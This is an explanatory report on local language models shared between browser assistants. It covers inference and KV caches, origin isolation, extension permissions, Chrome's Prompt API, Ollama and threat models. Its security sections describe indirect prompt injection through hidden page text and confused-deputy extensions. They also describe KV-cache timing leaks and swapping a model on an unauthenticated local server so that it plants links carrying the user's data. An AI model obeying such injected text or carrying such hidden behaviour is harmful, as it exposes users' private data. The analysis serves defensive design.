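# Local AI assistants in the browser and the security of models shared between applications

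## What does a reader need to know about browsers and language models?

A local AI assistant in the browser is a program, usually an extension, that uses a language model running on the user's own computer to answer questions or act for the user. It might summarise an article or draft a reply to an email. An assistant that chooses and carries out actions itself, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, is called an agent. Assistants from different developers can use the same copy of a model, called a shared model, which the browser, the operating system, another extension or a separate program supplies. The safety of this arrangement depends on how language models process text and on the rules browsers use to keep websites apart, which were developed separately.

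### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that define the function. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, so a conversation does not change the model itself.

Models that fit on a laptop are small by current standards. *WebLLM* (Ruan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes software that runs models inside a web page, and puts capable small models at one to eight billion parameters. An eight-billion-parameter model needs about 4 GB of memory if each parameter takes four bits. On a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip, a model of that size produced 41 tokens a second in the browser and 58 outside it. A 3.8-billion-parameter model produced 71 and 89, which is faster than people read.

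A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, identified by a number. Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and passes their numbers to the model. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes the two phases that follow. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, called decode, it produces one token per step, using each new token as input for the next step, until it produces a special end token. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness.

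The prefill phase requires a lot of calculation, and one long prompt can fully occupy a graphics processor, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026). The decode phase needs little calculation at each step but must read the model's weights and a growing store of earlier results from memory every time. For the user, a long prompt mostly delays the first word of the answer.

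That growing store is the KV cache. While the model processes a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the processing of later tokens draws on. The software keeps them, because otherwise every decode step would have to work through the entire text again. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of the cache in bytes as

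2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units within a layer), D the length of each list, S the number of tokens so far and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take separate space. Llama 3.1 8B, a typical laptop-sized model, has 32 layers, 8 such heads and lists of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number that comes to 128 KiB per token, or 1 GiB for a text of 8,192 tokens. The cache for one long conversation can therefore take up a quarter as much memory as the compressed weights.

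The keys and values of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same tokens therefore produce the same cache entries for those tokens, and a program that has kept the entries can skip that part of prefill. vLLM, a widely used model server, splits the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default, computes a short fingerprint of each block and reuses the entries for any block whose fingerprint it already has, as *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains. The saving is large within a single conversation, where each turn repeats everything before it. The people who design and configure a server decide whether it also reuses entries between different users or applications.

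Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. The window holds a session, which is one application's conversation with the model, with its own instructions and history. The instructions that a developer places before the user's text are called the system prompt. Chrome for Developers' *The Prompt API* (2025) describes what happens when a session outgrows the context window of Gemini Nano, the model that Google supplies with its Chrome browser. Chrome drops the oldest exchanges, one prompt and its reply at a time, until the new prompt fits, but it never drops the system prompt. If the new prompt still does not fit, the call fails and the history stays as it was.

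### Instructions and content in one stream

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the model processes text from at least three parties. The developer wrote the system prompt, the user typed the request, and a stranger wrote the page. Before prefill, software joins these texts using a chat template, a fixed pattern with markers that show where each message begins and whose it is supposed to be. The tokenizer then turns the result into a single list of numbers. Application developers rarely see these steps. MDN's *Prompt API*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, lists hiding tokenization and templating from them as a benefit of the interface.

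The markers are tokens like any others. Model makers train their models to give more weight to text marked as a system prompt. This usually works, but it is a learned tendency that no mechanism enforces. The model also has no way to check whether a label matches the text's real author. Chrome's interface lets an application insert messages labelled as the model's own earlier replies and write the opening of its next one, which is useful for restoring a saved conversation or forcing an answer into a certain format.

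SQL injection is a related problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written program pastes them into its own command to the database. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Current language models have no separate channel for data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison misleads people because these models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt.

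### How a browser keeps websites apart

Browsers enforce boundaries based on origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. In https://bank.example, the scheme is https, the host is bank.example and the port is 443, the default for https. Changing any of the three changes the origin, so the http version of the same address has a different origin. A program that answers requests on the user's own machine also has an origin, with localhost as the host.

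The same-origin policy stops scripts on one origin's pages from reading another origin's data. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, it is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. Once a user has signed in to a bank, the browser holds a cookie that identifies the user to the bank's server. If any page could request the account overview with that cookie and read the reply, a visit to one malicious site would expose the account. In an example from *Loading web pages*, part of WHATWG's HTML Standard, a script on a bank's page tries to inspect a charity's page, and the browser throws a security error.

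Many websites need data from other origins, so browsers support a controlled exception to the rule, called cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). The server that holds the data adds an Access-Control-Allow-Origin header to its reply, naming the origin whose scripts may read the reply. An asterisk instead of a name allows every origin, but browsers don't accept the asterisk if the request carried cookies or other credentials. Before making a request that could change something on the server, the browser usually sends a "preflight" request describing it, and sends the real request only if the server approves.

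Some requests, which MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* calls simple requests, skip the preflight. They include POST requests that send plain text. Web forms could always send such requests to any address, so the designers of CORS assumed that servers already guarded against them. If a script sends a simple request to a server that has not opted in, the script cannot read the reply, but the server still receives the request and may act on it.

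All of this relies on browser code being correct, and sometimes it isn't. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, counted 5 to 15 potentially exploitable bugs in the page-rendering parts of each version from Chrome 69 to 73. They therefore added a second layer of protection, described in Chromium's *Site Isolation*. Desktop Chrome puts pages from different sites into different operating-system processes, each with its own memory. Each process runs in a sandbox, which blocks direct access to things like files and devices. A more privileged browser process checks these processes' requests. An attacker who takes over one site's process still has to get past that check to reach another site's data.

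The division is by site, which is slightly broader than an origin. A site is the scheme plus the registered domain, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com may share a process. Chrome on Android provides less protection because it isolates only some sites to save memory.

### What an extension may do

An extension is a small program that a user adds to the browser, and an assistant built as one typically has three parts. A service worker runs in the background and responds to events. A content script runs inside a web page, where it can read and change the page. A side panel appears beside the page and can stay open as the user moves between tabs. To summarise an article, the content script collects the text and sends it in a message to the service worker or the panel, which prompts the model, and the panel displays the answer.

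Chrome trusts these parts to different degrees. The service worker and the panel run in the extension's own process, under the extension's origin. The content script runs in the web page's process. The page cannot access the script's variables, but Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts* explains that the two share the DOM, the browser's working copy of the page's contents. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* therefore advises developers to trust an extension's content scripts less than its other parts.

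An extension's access depends on the permissions in its manifest, a file that comes with it. A host permission covers named sites or a pattern of addresses, and the pattern "https://\*/" covers every site that uses https. This permission lets the extension insert scripts into the sites covered and read their replies to its requests. With further permissions, the extension can read cookies and alter network traffic, according to Chrome for Developers' *Declare permissions*.

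An extension with access to all sites is thus exempt from the same-origin policy by design. According to Chrome for Developers' *Cross-origin network requests*, web pages and content scripts must obey the policy when they request data, but an extension's service worker need not do so for sites where it has host permission. Password managers need this exemption, as do assistants meant to help on any open page. The safeguard is the user's consent at installation, but a single click grants all of this access. For an extension that asks for every site, Chrome for Developers' *Declare permissions and warn users* gives the warning as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit".

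The narrower activeTab permission gives an extension temporary access to the current tab after the user invokes it, for example by clicking its icon. This is enough for an assistant that summarises pages on request, but an agent that works through several sites by itself needs broader access.

### Three terms from computer security

A side channel leaks information through timing or hardware use instead of through the data an interface returns. The best-known example in browsers is Spectre, a family of attacks that infer the contents of memory from the processor's behaviour. Braun notes in *Origins, Sites and other Terminologies* that these attacks can expose any memory within the same process, which is one reason Chrome gives each site its own process.

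In an indirect prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email, as if the user or developer had given them. The attacker only has to place text where the assistant will read it, and doesn't need access to the assistant itself.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. An extension that fetches any address named in a message could become one, because a malicious page may be able to forge the message and get data that the browser would not let it read directly.

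### Two assistants and a bank

For example, a user might have installed two assistants from different developers. The mail assistant summarises messages and drafts replies, and has a host permission for the user's webmail site only. The shopping assistant compares prices. Because a shop can be at any address, the assistant's developer asked for access to all sites, and the user agreed. Both assistants send their prompts to the same local model, which has one set of weights in memory and a separate session for each assistant. The user has the webmail site open in one tab, a shop in another, and their bank, where they are signed in, in a third.

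The browser's rules prevent the shop's page from reading the mail or the bank account. The mail assistant can read the mail but not the bank page. The shopping assistant has permission to read all three tabs, although its job concerns only the shop. Nobody has asked either assistant about the bank. Neither extension can read the other's memory, because Chrome runs them in separate processes. The model processes text from both extensions, with private messages in one session and product pages written by strangers in the other.

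## How can assistants from different developers run on one model?

The mail assistant and the shopping assistant in the example share a model that neither developer supplied. The model might have come with the browser or operating system, or it might run in a separate program such as Ollama or in a third extension that offers its model to websites. The source of the model determines who can replace it, which programs can send it prompts, and what the assistants share besides the weights.

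### Each extension loads its own model

An extension can download a model and run it entirely inside the browser. Ruan and colleagues built WebLLM to do this with standard web technologies. A compiler first converts an open model into weights and a code library, and the extension fetches both from a web server. The graphics processor does most of the arithmetic, which the browser sends to it through an interface called WebGPU. The same WebGPU code works on an Apple laptop and on one with an NVIDIA card. WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run at close to native speed, handles other work such as managing the KV cache. The model runs in a background thread called a web worker, so the assistant's window doesn't freeze while the model is busy.

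If both assistants work this way, Chrome stores each model under the origin of the extension that downloaded it, and neither assistant can use or alter the other's copy. Both send their computations to the same graphics processor through a process that Chrome runs for all pages and extensions, but each has its own weights and KV cache.

This arrangement gives developers a lot of control, because they choose the model, test their prompts against it and decide when to change it. But each developer's copy takes up disk space and memory on the user's device, even if two developers picked the same model. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), the notice that proposed releasing Chrome's built-in model interface to websites, gives savings in bandwidth and disk space as a reason to prefer a model from the browser.

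*Models belong in every browser*, from Web Models API, proposes a different browser interface meant to keep the developer's choice of model and avoid duplicate copies. A page would name the exact open-weight model it needs. The browser would keep one copy of the weights for all sites that name that model, and would ask the user before giving each site access.

### The browser supplies the model

Chrome supplies Gemini Nano, and one download serves every extension and website that uses it. Extensions have been able to prompt the model through the Prompt API since Chrome 138, and websites since Chrome 148, which Google (2026) announced on May 5. In a summary of its 2026 developer conference, Google advertised that the browser "manages and shares optimized models across sites". Chrome passes prompts from pages and extensions to a separate, shared model service, and they never handle the weights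 themselves.

Chrome's own features also use the model. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* lists page summaries, writing help, tab organisation and scam warnings. A user who has never installed an assistant may therefore already have the model.

Gemini Nano comes in several sizes. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome runs a short test program on the graphics processor to choose between a variant with about four billion parameters and one with about two billion. Chrome can also run the model on the main processor. According to Chrome for Developers, this requires 16 GB of memory and four cores, while running it on the graphics processor requires more than 4 GB of graphics memory. The computer must run Windows 10 or 11, macOS 13 or later, Linux, or ChromeOS on a Chromebook Plus, and it needs an unmetered internet connection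 for the download.

The installed model takes up only about 4 GB, but Chrome's developer documentation lists a requirement of 22 GB of free disk space. Google's support page for users lists about 20 GB, as Kerns (2026) reported in August in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*. The extra space presumably keeps the download from filling the disk, since Chrome deletes the model when free space runs low.

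Chromium's source code includes the interface but no model, so other browsers built on Chromium have to supply their own. Microsoft Edge offers the same Prompt API, and for about a year it used Phi-4-mini, a four-billion-parameter model. According to Edge's documentation, the model required 5.5 GB of graphics memory, and Microsoft (2026) acknowledged in June that such requirements had limited the number of devices that could run it. In November, Microsoft replaced it with Aion Instruct. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that the new model has 2.3 billion parameters and a context window of 32,768 tokens, and that anyone can download its weights. Microsoft designed it to run on weaker graphics processors and on machines without one. Websites can prompt it through an origin trial, a temporary test for which developers register their sites.

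The same web page's code thus uses one model in Chrome and another in Edge. It may soon use a third, because Google's *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* has given participants instructions for testing Gemma 4, a newer Google model, with the Prompt API. Bogadi argues that developers who use language models already expect their behaviour to vary. Such variation may be fine for drafting a product description, but a developer who has tested an assistant's resistance to malicious text on one model can't assume that another will respond the same way.

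### One call to the Prompt API, step by step

Suppose the shopping assistant uses Chrome's built-in model, and the user opens its side panel and clicks a button to compare two products.

The assistant first calls `LanguageModel.availability()` and states which languages and kinds of input it expects. MDN's *Using the Prompt API* lists four possible results: "unavailable", "downloadable", "downloading" and "available". An assistant that requests image output gets "unavailable", because the interface accepts text, images and sound but returns only text. This check normally changes nothing on the machine. According to Google, however, it can trigger the model download soon after a new browser profile starts up if Chrome's scam detection is active.

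Next, the assistant calls `LanguageModel.create()`. This call requires transient activation, meaning the user must have recently clicked, pressed a key or done something similar. According to MDN, the rule stops applications from using the model's resources without user interaction, and it also covers other methods of the interface. Chrome for Developers mentions it only for the call that starts the download and creates the session. In either case, an ordinary click is enough, and the user doesn't have to know that the click involves a model. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, a security company's analysis, notes that Chrome shows no consent prompt when an HTTPS site runs the model.

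If the model isn't on the machine yet, the same call starts the download, and the assistant can pass a `monitor` function to show its progress. The download continues if the user closes the tab. If the user closes the browser, the download resumes the next time the browser starts, as long as that is within 30 days. Some of Chrome's other AI interfaces also need LoRA weights, a small set of adjustments that specialise the model for a task such as proofreading. Chrome downloads these with the model when an application calls one of those interfaces. If the mail assistant has already triggered the main model's download, the shopping assistant doesn't need to start another.

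`create()` returns a session, which the assistant can give a system prompt and a few example exchanges. Extensions can also set `topK`, the number of candidates the software considers for each token, and `temperature`, which controls how random the choice is. Chrome offers these settings to websites only in an origin trial. The mail assistant has a different session, and the interface has no command for listing or opening another application's sessions.

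The assistant then sends the product descriptions and the question with `prompt()`, which returns the complete answer, or `promptStreaming()`, which returns it piece by piece. It can attach a schema that fixes the form of the answer, such as a single number or a choice between true and false. The schema guarantees that the assistant's code can read the answer, though the answer may still be wrong. The assistant can also send the descriptions with `append()` before the user has finished typing. The model then does their prefill early, so the first word of the answer arrives sooner.

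The assistant can call `clone()` to compare a third product without losing the earlier conversation. According to Chrome's documentation and MDN's, this forks the session, including everything said so far. According to Microsoft's documentation for Edge, it starts a new session with the same settings but without the earlier exchanges. The difference could matter for privacy, because a developer who relied on Microsoft's description and ran the code in Chrome would carry one conversation into the next.

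When the assistant has finished, it calls `destroy()`, which stops any work in progress and frees the session's resources. Reloading the page also ends the session, because the browser doesn't save it by default. To continue a conversation later, an application has to store the text and send it again.

The page or window making these calls must have loaded over a secure connection, and by default it must be a top-level window or a frame of the same origin. For example, another company's advertisement in a frame on a shop's page can't use the model unless the shop's page grants permission with the attribute `allow="language-model"`. Web workers can't call the Prompt API at all because, according to Chrome for Developers, a worker has no obvious document whose permissions Chrome could check. This restriction doesn't affect the shopping assistant, which makes its calls from its side panel. A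 user can turn the model off in Chrome's settings, and an employer can use one policy to prevent the download or another to block only the interfaces through which sites and extensions call the model.

The model can change between two calls. Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts, downloads it in full and switches to it without interrupting service. Google provides no way for code on a page to check which version it is using. Chrome can also delete the model, even while it is answering a prompt, if disk space runs short or a policy disables it. An update or deletion affects the mail and shopping assistants at the same time, and their developers cannot control either event.

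### The operating system supplies the model

A model can also serve desktop and phone apps. In *LLM as a System Service on Mobile Devices*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a phone's operating system should offer a language model to apps, as it already offers location or notifications. At the time, Google had just released a preview of AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano.

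One argument for sharing a model is that a single general model can do the work of many specialised ones. In one study, a model with seven billion parameters was more accurate on most common mobile AI tasks than the specialised models it was compared with. Another is that if every app brought its own model, the copies would soon exhaust the phone's memory. Apps could load their models only when needed, but on a Xiaomi 14 phone, loading a compressed seven-billion-parameter model took 4.76 seconds, long enough to generate 95 tokens. Chip designers would also benefit from knowing in advance which model a phone will run.

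In Yin and colleagues' prototype, the model runs in its own process and apps send it requests. An app opens a session with an optional system prompt, adds prompts to it and deletes the session when it is no longer useful. The Prompt API has a similar design. Yin and colleagues also consider it an advantage that the operating system has access to all apps' requests, because it can then process several together or reuse cached work between them.

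Apple's Foundation Models framework, released with iOS 26 and macOS 26 in September 2025, similarly lets apps prompt the model behind Apple's own AI features, which has about three billion parameters. Developers can train an adapter, Apple's counterpart to the LoRA weights in Chrome, but must retrain it when Apple changes the underlying model.

Windows has had a built-in model called Phi Silica. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) sets out Microsoft's plan to replace it with the model Edge now uses and to support graphics processors. The new model has nearly 40 percent fewer parameters than Phi Silica and accepts nine times as much text, according to *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

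A browser extension can't call these system interfaces directly. In Chrome, it needs a companion program on the user's machine and communicates with it through a channel called native messaging. Safari extensions come packaged inside an app, which can prompt Apple's model for them.

The browser can also act as the go-between. Bogadi reports that Google is developing a version of the Prompt API for Android that uses the operating system's model. Chrome would pass a website's prompt to the system. The operating system can tell Chrome from other apps, but it would probably have to rely on Chrome to keep websites' sessions separate.

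### A local model server supplies the model

Ollama and LM Studio are programs that download open models and run them for other software on the same machine. They accept requests over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Ollama normally listens on port 11434 on localhost, and LM Studio on port 1234. A code editor, a note-taking program and a browser assistant can all send prompts to the same address.

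If the mail assistant uses Ollama, its extension needs a host permission for the local address. Ollama also checks the origin of each browser request, so the user may have to add the extension to a list of allowed origins. In each request, the assistant specifies a model and sends the whole conversation so far. Ollama loads the model if it isn't already in memory, returns the answer, and by default unloads the model after five minutes without requests.

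The assistant keeps the conversation history and sends it again with every request, so the server holds no lasting session. To avoid repeating the prefill, Ollama keeps KV caches from recent requests and looks for one that begins with the same tokens as the new prompt, regardless of which program sent the earlier request.

This arrangement gives the user the widest choice of models, and one server can offer several. Two assistants share weights only if they use the same model. If the mail assistant uses Llama and the shopping assistant uses Gemma, Ollama has to hold both in memory or keep switching between them.

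The server also gives its clients more power than a browser gives websites. In Chrome, a website can trigger the download of the built-in model but can't replace it. Ollama uses one interface for both prompting and managing models, and by default it requires no password. Any program that can reach the server can delete a model or replace it with one of the same name that has a different system prompt or chat template. This is convenient for a single user who trusts every program on the machine, but it also makes these servers attractive to attackers.

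### One extension serves websites

Before browsers came with their own models, some developers built extensions that gave web pages access to one. The window.ai extension, released in 2023, adds an object of the same name to web pages. When a page calls it, a content script passes the request to the extension's background code, which prompts a model and sends the answer back the same way. The user chooses a local model or a cloud service in the extension's settings.

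Later extensions focused on local models. WebextLLM runs them inside the browser with WebLLM, so that many sites can share the extension's copy of a model. AiBrow can run them in a helper program outside the browser, which avoids some of the browser's limits on speed and memory.

An extension can also imitate the Prompt API. Bogadi mentions that extensions and programming frameworks have already done this with various models. A page that calls `LanguageModel.create()` may therefore be using a model that the browser maker did not provide. Every prompt and answer passes through the extension's code, so websites and their users have to trust the extension's developer as they would otherwise trust the browser maker. The developer can also change the model, or how the extension handles prompts, with an ordinary update.

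### How much memory sharing saves

Sharing removes duplicate weights, but each session still needs its own KV cache. At 128 KiB per token, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a session of 4,096 tokens needs 512 MiB, or about 0.54 GB. Suppose a user has three assistants, each with one session of that length, and the model's weights take 4 GB. If each assistant loads its own copy, together they need 3 × (4 + 0.54) = 13.6 GB, which would leave little room for anything else on a laptop with 16 GB. If they share one copy, they need 4 + 3 × 0.54 = 5.6 GB. Sharing saves 8 GB, the size of two copies of the weights, regardless of session length, so the saving is a smaller share of the total when sessions are longer.

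| Memory for three assistants | 4,096 tokens each | 32,768 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the model | 13.6 GB | 24.9 GB |
| One shared copy | 5.6 GB | 16.9 GB |

These figures leave out working memory and the assistants' own code. At the longer length, the three caches take up about three times as much space as the shared weights, so whoever supplies the model has to decide what to do with idle sessions.

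The problem was worse for the models that Yin and colleagues studied. Llama2-7B has 32 key-value heads, four times as many as Llama 3.1 8B, so a 4,096-token session takes up 2 GiB, more than half the size of the compressed weights. Deleting an idle session frees memory, but the model has to process the whole text again when the user comes back, which took almost 23 seconds on the Xiaomi phone.

A system called LLMS divides each cache into chunks of 16 tokens. It measures how much attention the model pays to each chunk and compresses the less important ones more heavily. It copies chunks to disk after each call so it can free memory quickly when another app needs it. When the user returns to a session, LLMS reads some of the missing chunks from disk while recalculating others.

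Yin and colleagues tested this on a phone and two small computers, using 72 hours of simulated requests. Switching between sessions was on average 9.7 times faster than with a method that also moved chunks to disk but compressed them all equally. They found no noticeable loss of accuracy on six datasets. They simulated the requests because they knew of no public record of real use, so the speedup in real use could be larger or smaller. With their approach, the service can also keep text from a user's session in memory or on disk for hours or days after the app last used it.

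### What each arrangement shares

In the table below, "separate sessions" means that the interface gives each application its own conversation. The term doesn't cover how the underlying software stores or reuses the KV cache.

| Source of the model | Weights | Running process | KV cache | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extension | One copy per extension | Separate, except for Chrome's graphics process | Separate | Each developer, for that extension only |
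| Browser | One copy for the browser's sites and extensions | Shared model service | Separate sessions; the browser controls storage and reuse | The browser maker; users and administrators can turn it off |
| Operating system | One copy for participating apps | Shared system service | Separate sessions; the system controls storage and reuse | The maker of the operating system |
| Local model server | One copy for programs that request the same model | Shared server | Ollama can reuse matching entries between programs | The user and, by default in Ollama, any program that can reach the server |
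| One extension serving websites | One copy for the sites it serves, if the model is local | The extension or its helper program | The extension or its helper controls storage and reuse | The extension's developer, and the user where the extension offers a choice |

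## Which trust boundaries hold when a model is local and shared, and which break?

A shared model involves parties that the same-origin policy doesn't cover, such as the company that trained the model and the other programs on the user's machine. To judge whether the mail in the running example is safe from the shopping assistant, we need a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they control and what they could do with that control.

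### Who depends on whom

Six parties matter to the two assistants, and each can harm the others in its own way.

| Party | What it controls | What the others trust it not to do |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which extensions and programs run, and with what permissions | Install malicious software, or approve an assistant's work without reading it |
| Assistant developer | The extension's code, system prompt and network requests | Collect or pass on more than the task needs |
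| Website | The text of its own pages, and its own sessions with the model | Hide instructions for an assistant in a page, or tie up the model |
| Other installed programs | Files and local network addresses within their reach | Read stored conversations, or replace the model on a local server |
| Browser or system maker | The software that runs the model and separates sessions | Mix up sessions, or collect prompts |
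| Model supplier | The weights and usually the chat template | Train in hidden behaviour that certain words set off |

One company may appear in several rows. Google makes both Chrome and Gemini Nano, so a person who already trusts Chrome with passwords takes on little extra risk by also trusting Google to supply the model. An Ollama user picks the model, often from a company whose other software they have never used. Websites can be victims or attackers. The webmail site's operator wants to keep messages away from the shopping assistant, while a shop might hide instructions on its page, hoping an assistant will follow them.

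Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, written for people who build browser features, aims mainly to stop attackers from running arbitrary code and to stop one origin from learning a user's information from another. Chromium's developers don't try to hide the weights or the model's output from the user, because that isn't feasible on a device the user owns. For the same reason, an assistant's developer should not put secrets in a system prompt on the user's machine.

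*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) uses a different threat model, in which the extension is the adversary and the user is the victim. The extension doesn't need to break any browser rule, because the user has given it access to the pages it reads. Perfectly separating the model's sessions would protect the mail assistant's conversation from the shopping assistant, but the shopping assistant could still read the open webmail tab directly. This risk comes from the shopping assistant's permission to read all sites, and would be the same if each assistant had its own model.

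### Weights, state, hardware and control

Applications that use the same model can share up to four things: its fixed weights, stored state such as old conversations, the hardware, and control over which model runs. The weights alone do not carry information from one application to another.

Suppose the mail assistant's session contains the text m and the shopping assistant's session contains the text s. With weights w, the probability that the shopping assistant receives a particular answer y is

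P(y | s, w)

The mail does not appear in this expression. If m had been a different message, the shopping assistant would have received the same answers with the same probabilities, so no question it asks can extract the mail from the model. The argument requires w to stay the same while people use the model, as it ordinarily does.

A leak can happen only if one of these conditions fails. Text from m can end up in s if software stores it and later adds it to the wrong prompt. It can end up in w if somebody trains the model on the user's mail. The shopping assistant might also observe something other than y, such as how long the answer took. Tampering doesn't require a leak, but the attacker has to replace w or change the text around s, which requires control over the model.

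Real systems depart slightly from the formula. When a server processes several requests in one batch, the batch size can affect how it rounds its arithmetic, which occasionally changes a token. The shopping assistant might in principle detect such a change, but this would reveal only how busy the machine was, which is a faint form of observable hardware use.

Every application that shares a model gets whatever the supplier trained into its fixed weights. If the model tends to obey a certain kind of malicious text, every assistant that uses it has that weakness.

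**Stored state** is everything software keeps from earlier use, including conversation histories, KV caches and any adapter trained on one person's data. When an assistant seems to remember a user, the memory is usually in this stored state, not in the model's weights. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited memory in five commercial AI agents and had to use their web interfaces because the companies' APIs lack long-term memory. Chrome's built-in model also lacks it, so applications have to resend old messages to resume a conversation.

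An experiment by Vekaria and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave ten assistants facts about an invented person, a rich man from southern California who liked equestrian sports, and later asked about him in a new tab. When they supplied the facts through web searches, the Copilot: AI Assistant extension retained all five, while MaxAI retained none. Both used GPT-4o mini by default, so the difference must come from what each extension stored or how it prompted the model. The Copilot extension kept the user's entire chat history in a browser database and sent all of it with every new question.

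In the running example, the mail assistant can keep its history in its own extension's storage, which the shopping assistant can't read. But the shared model service keeps both assistants' KV caches in its memory. If the service reuses matching entries between the two assistants, the shopping assistant's answer starts sooner, but its probabilities are the same as without reuse, because the entries match only where the text does. A leak through the cache therefore requires stored entries and a way to time responses, and researchers have measured how much an attacker can recover this way.

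**Hardware** is the graphics processor or main processor on which both sessions run. If the shopping assistant's answer starts late, the mail assistant may be processing a long message. The shopping assistant can detect this delay without any weights or stored text passing between the sessions. Two assistants with separate copies of a model would have the same problem if they shared a graphics processor.

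**Control** means the power to choose or alter the model, its chat template or its default instructions. Google has this power over Gemini Nano, and neither assistant does. If they use Ollama instead, the shopping assistant's extension may have enough access to the server to replace the mail assistant's model with one of the same name. The replacement could include an instruction to add a certain link to every reply. The mail assistant would keep sending it prompts, and its developer would have no reason to notice the change.

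An attacker who controls the model can also make it leak data by having it write details from the user's messages into the address of that link. The attacker would receive those details when somebody clicks it. This attack works even if the server keeps every session separate and stores nothing.

### Rules for browsers that share a model

The most detailed public privacy and security rules for AI models in the browser are in the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *Writing Assistance APIs*, a draft specification for browser interfaces that summarise, write and rewrite text. The draft specification for the Prompt API, which accepts free-form prompts, requires browsers to follow the same rules.

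The December 2025 text prohibits browsers from training or fine-tuning models on user input. Browsers also must not "store user input in a way that models can consult in the future". The group's example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and adds matching passages to the prompt. If a browser did this with everything the user had typed, a shop's website could ask the model for the user's home address and get the one they had typed into a form on another site.

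This rule is narrower than a ban on keeping data. A browser could write every prompt to a file that the model never reads and still comply. Edge, for instance, has an optional setting that logs information about the model on the user's machine for debugging. It is less clear how the rule applies to a KV cache. The model uses cached entries, but normally only when the new prompt already contains the same text, so they add nothing to the answer. The group's rules on shared hardware cover fairness between pages, for example through queues and limits on the number of requests, but not what a page could infer from its waiting time.

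The draft also has little formal weight. It comes from a community group and is neither a W3C standard nor on the standards track. A browser maker that ignored the rule on user input would face criticism but no penalty from the W3C.

Chromium's guidelines are stricter about model output and require developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. Developers may not use a model to clean up untrusted data, and they must treat its answers as untrusted too. If the mail assistant uses the model to check whether a message is dangerous, it can use a schema to force a yes or no. But the sender wrote part of the prompt, so under this rule the sender may have chosen the answer. The schema protects the code that reads the answer by limiting the attacker to two words, but it doesn't make the answer reliable.

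The assumption about "all output" is deliberately pessimistic, since a hidden instruction on a shop's page often fails. It still makes sense as a rule for designing software, because an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one that works. The assumption applies to each session individually, so the shop's text can corrupt the comparison that the shopping assistant shows, but it doesn't reach the mail assistant's answers as long as their sessions stay separate.

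According to Chromium's guidelines, large models will have to serve several purposes, so developers need to separate sessions properly. The guidelines warn that even then, side channels will probably leak something about earlier inputs, but they offer no specific remedy. They also count weights trained on data from the user's device as sensitive data, since the weights may reveal something about the user.

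The guidelines also cover the software that runs the model, which is usually written in a memory-unsafe language. If that software processes complex data, such as images, from an untrusted source, it must run in a sandbox. Developers may treat a model as being as safe as other Chrome code if they can verify where it came from, for instance because Chrome's component updater delivered it. The browser maker does not verify the source of a model that a user downloads into Ollama.

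### When the operating system supplies the model

A browser maker can apply these rules to its own model service, but it has less control over a model that belongs to the operating system. The Web Machine Learning Community Group permits browsers to use such models. It still holds browser makers responsible for ensuring that nothing stores user input where the model can access it and that one page doesn't disrupt another, even though they may be unable to inspect the operating system's code.

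The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals for new web features, discussed this problem in May 2025. One reviewer explained that Chrome's team wanted to avoid the operating system's interface partly because it "might take inputs into a common context that is not origin-aware". A system service might recognise that two prompts came from Chrome and store them in the same context, without knowing that one came from a bank's site and the other from a shop's. The bank's text could then leak to the shop, and instructions hidden in the shop's text could affect answers on the bank's site.

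The remark described a possibility, and nobody in the discussion named a system that worked this way. At a later meeting, Marcos Cáceres, another reviewer, reported a related case in which text from an input field that used Apple Intelligence had turned up in a ChatGPT history. A colleague called it a bug, and a third reviewer thought some users might want it. The example shows that a system model can have connections that are hidden from a website, and perhaps from the browser.

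In August 2025, the reviewers published an assessment that objected, among other things, to the lack of a threat model covering prompt injection, leaks of history and contamination between origins. Domenic Denicola, who worked on the interface at Google, replied the same day, arguing that the rule on user input addressed the leaks and contamination, and that prompt injection was not a concern because developers supply the prompts themselves. Several of Denicola's other corrections were about quotations that did not appear in the documents under review. The reviewers apologised, withdrew their assessment and promised a new one.

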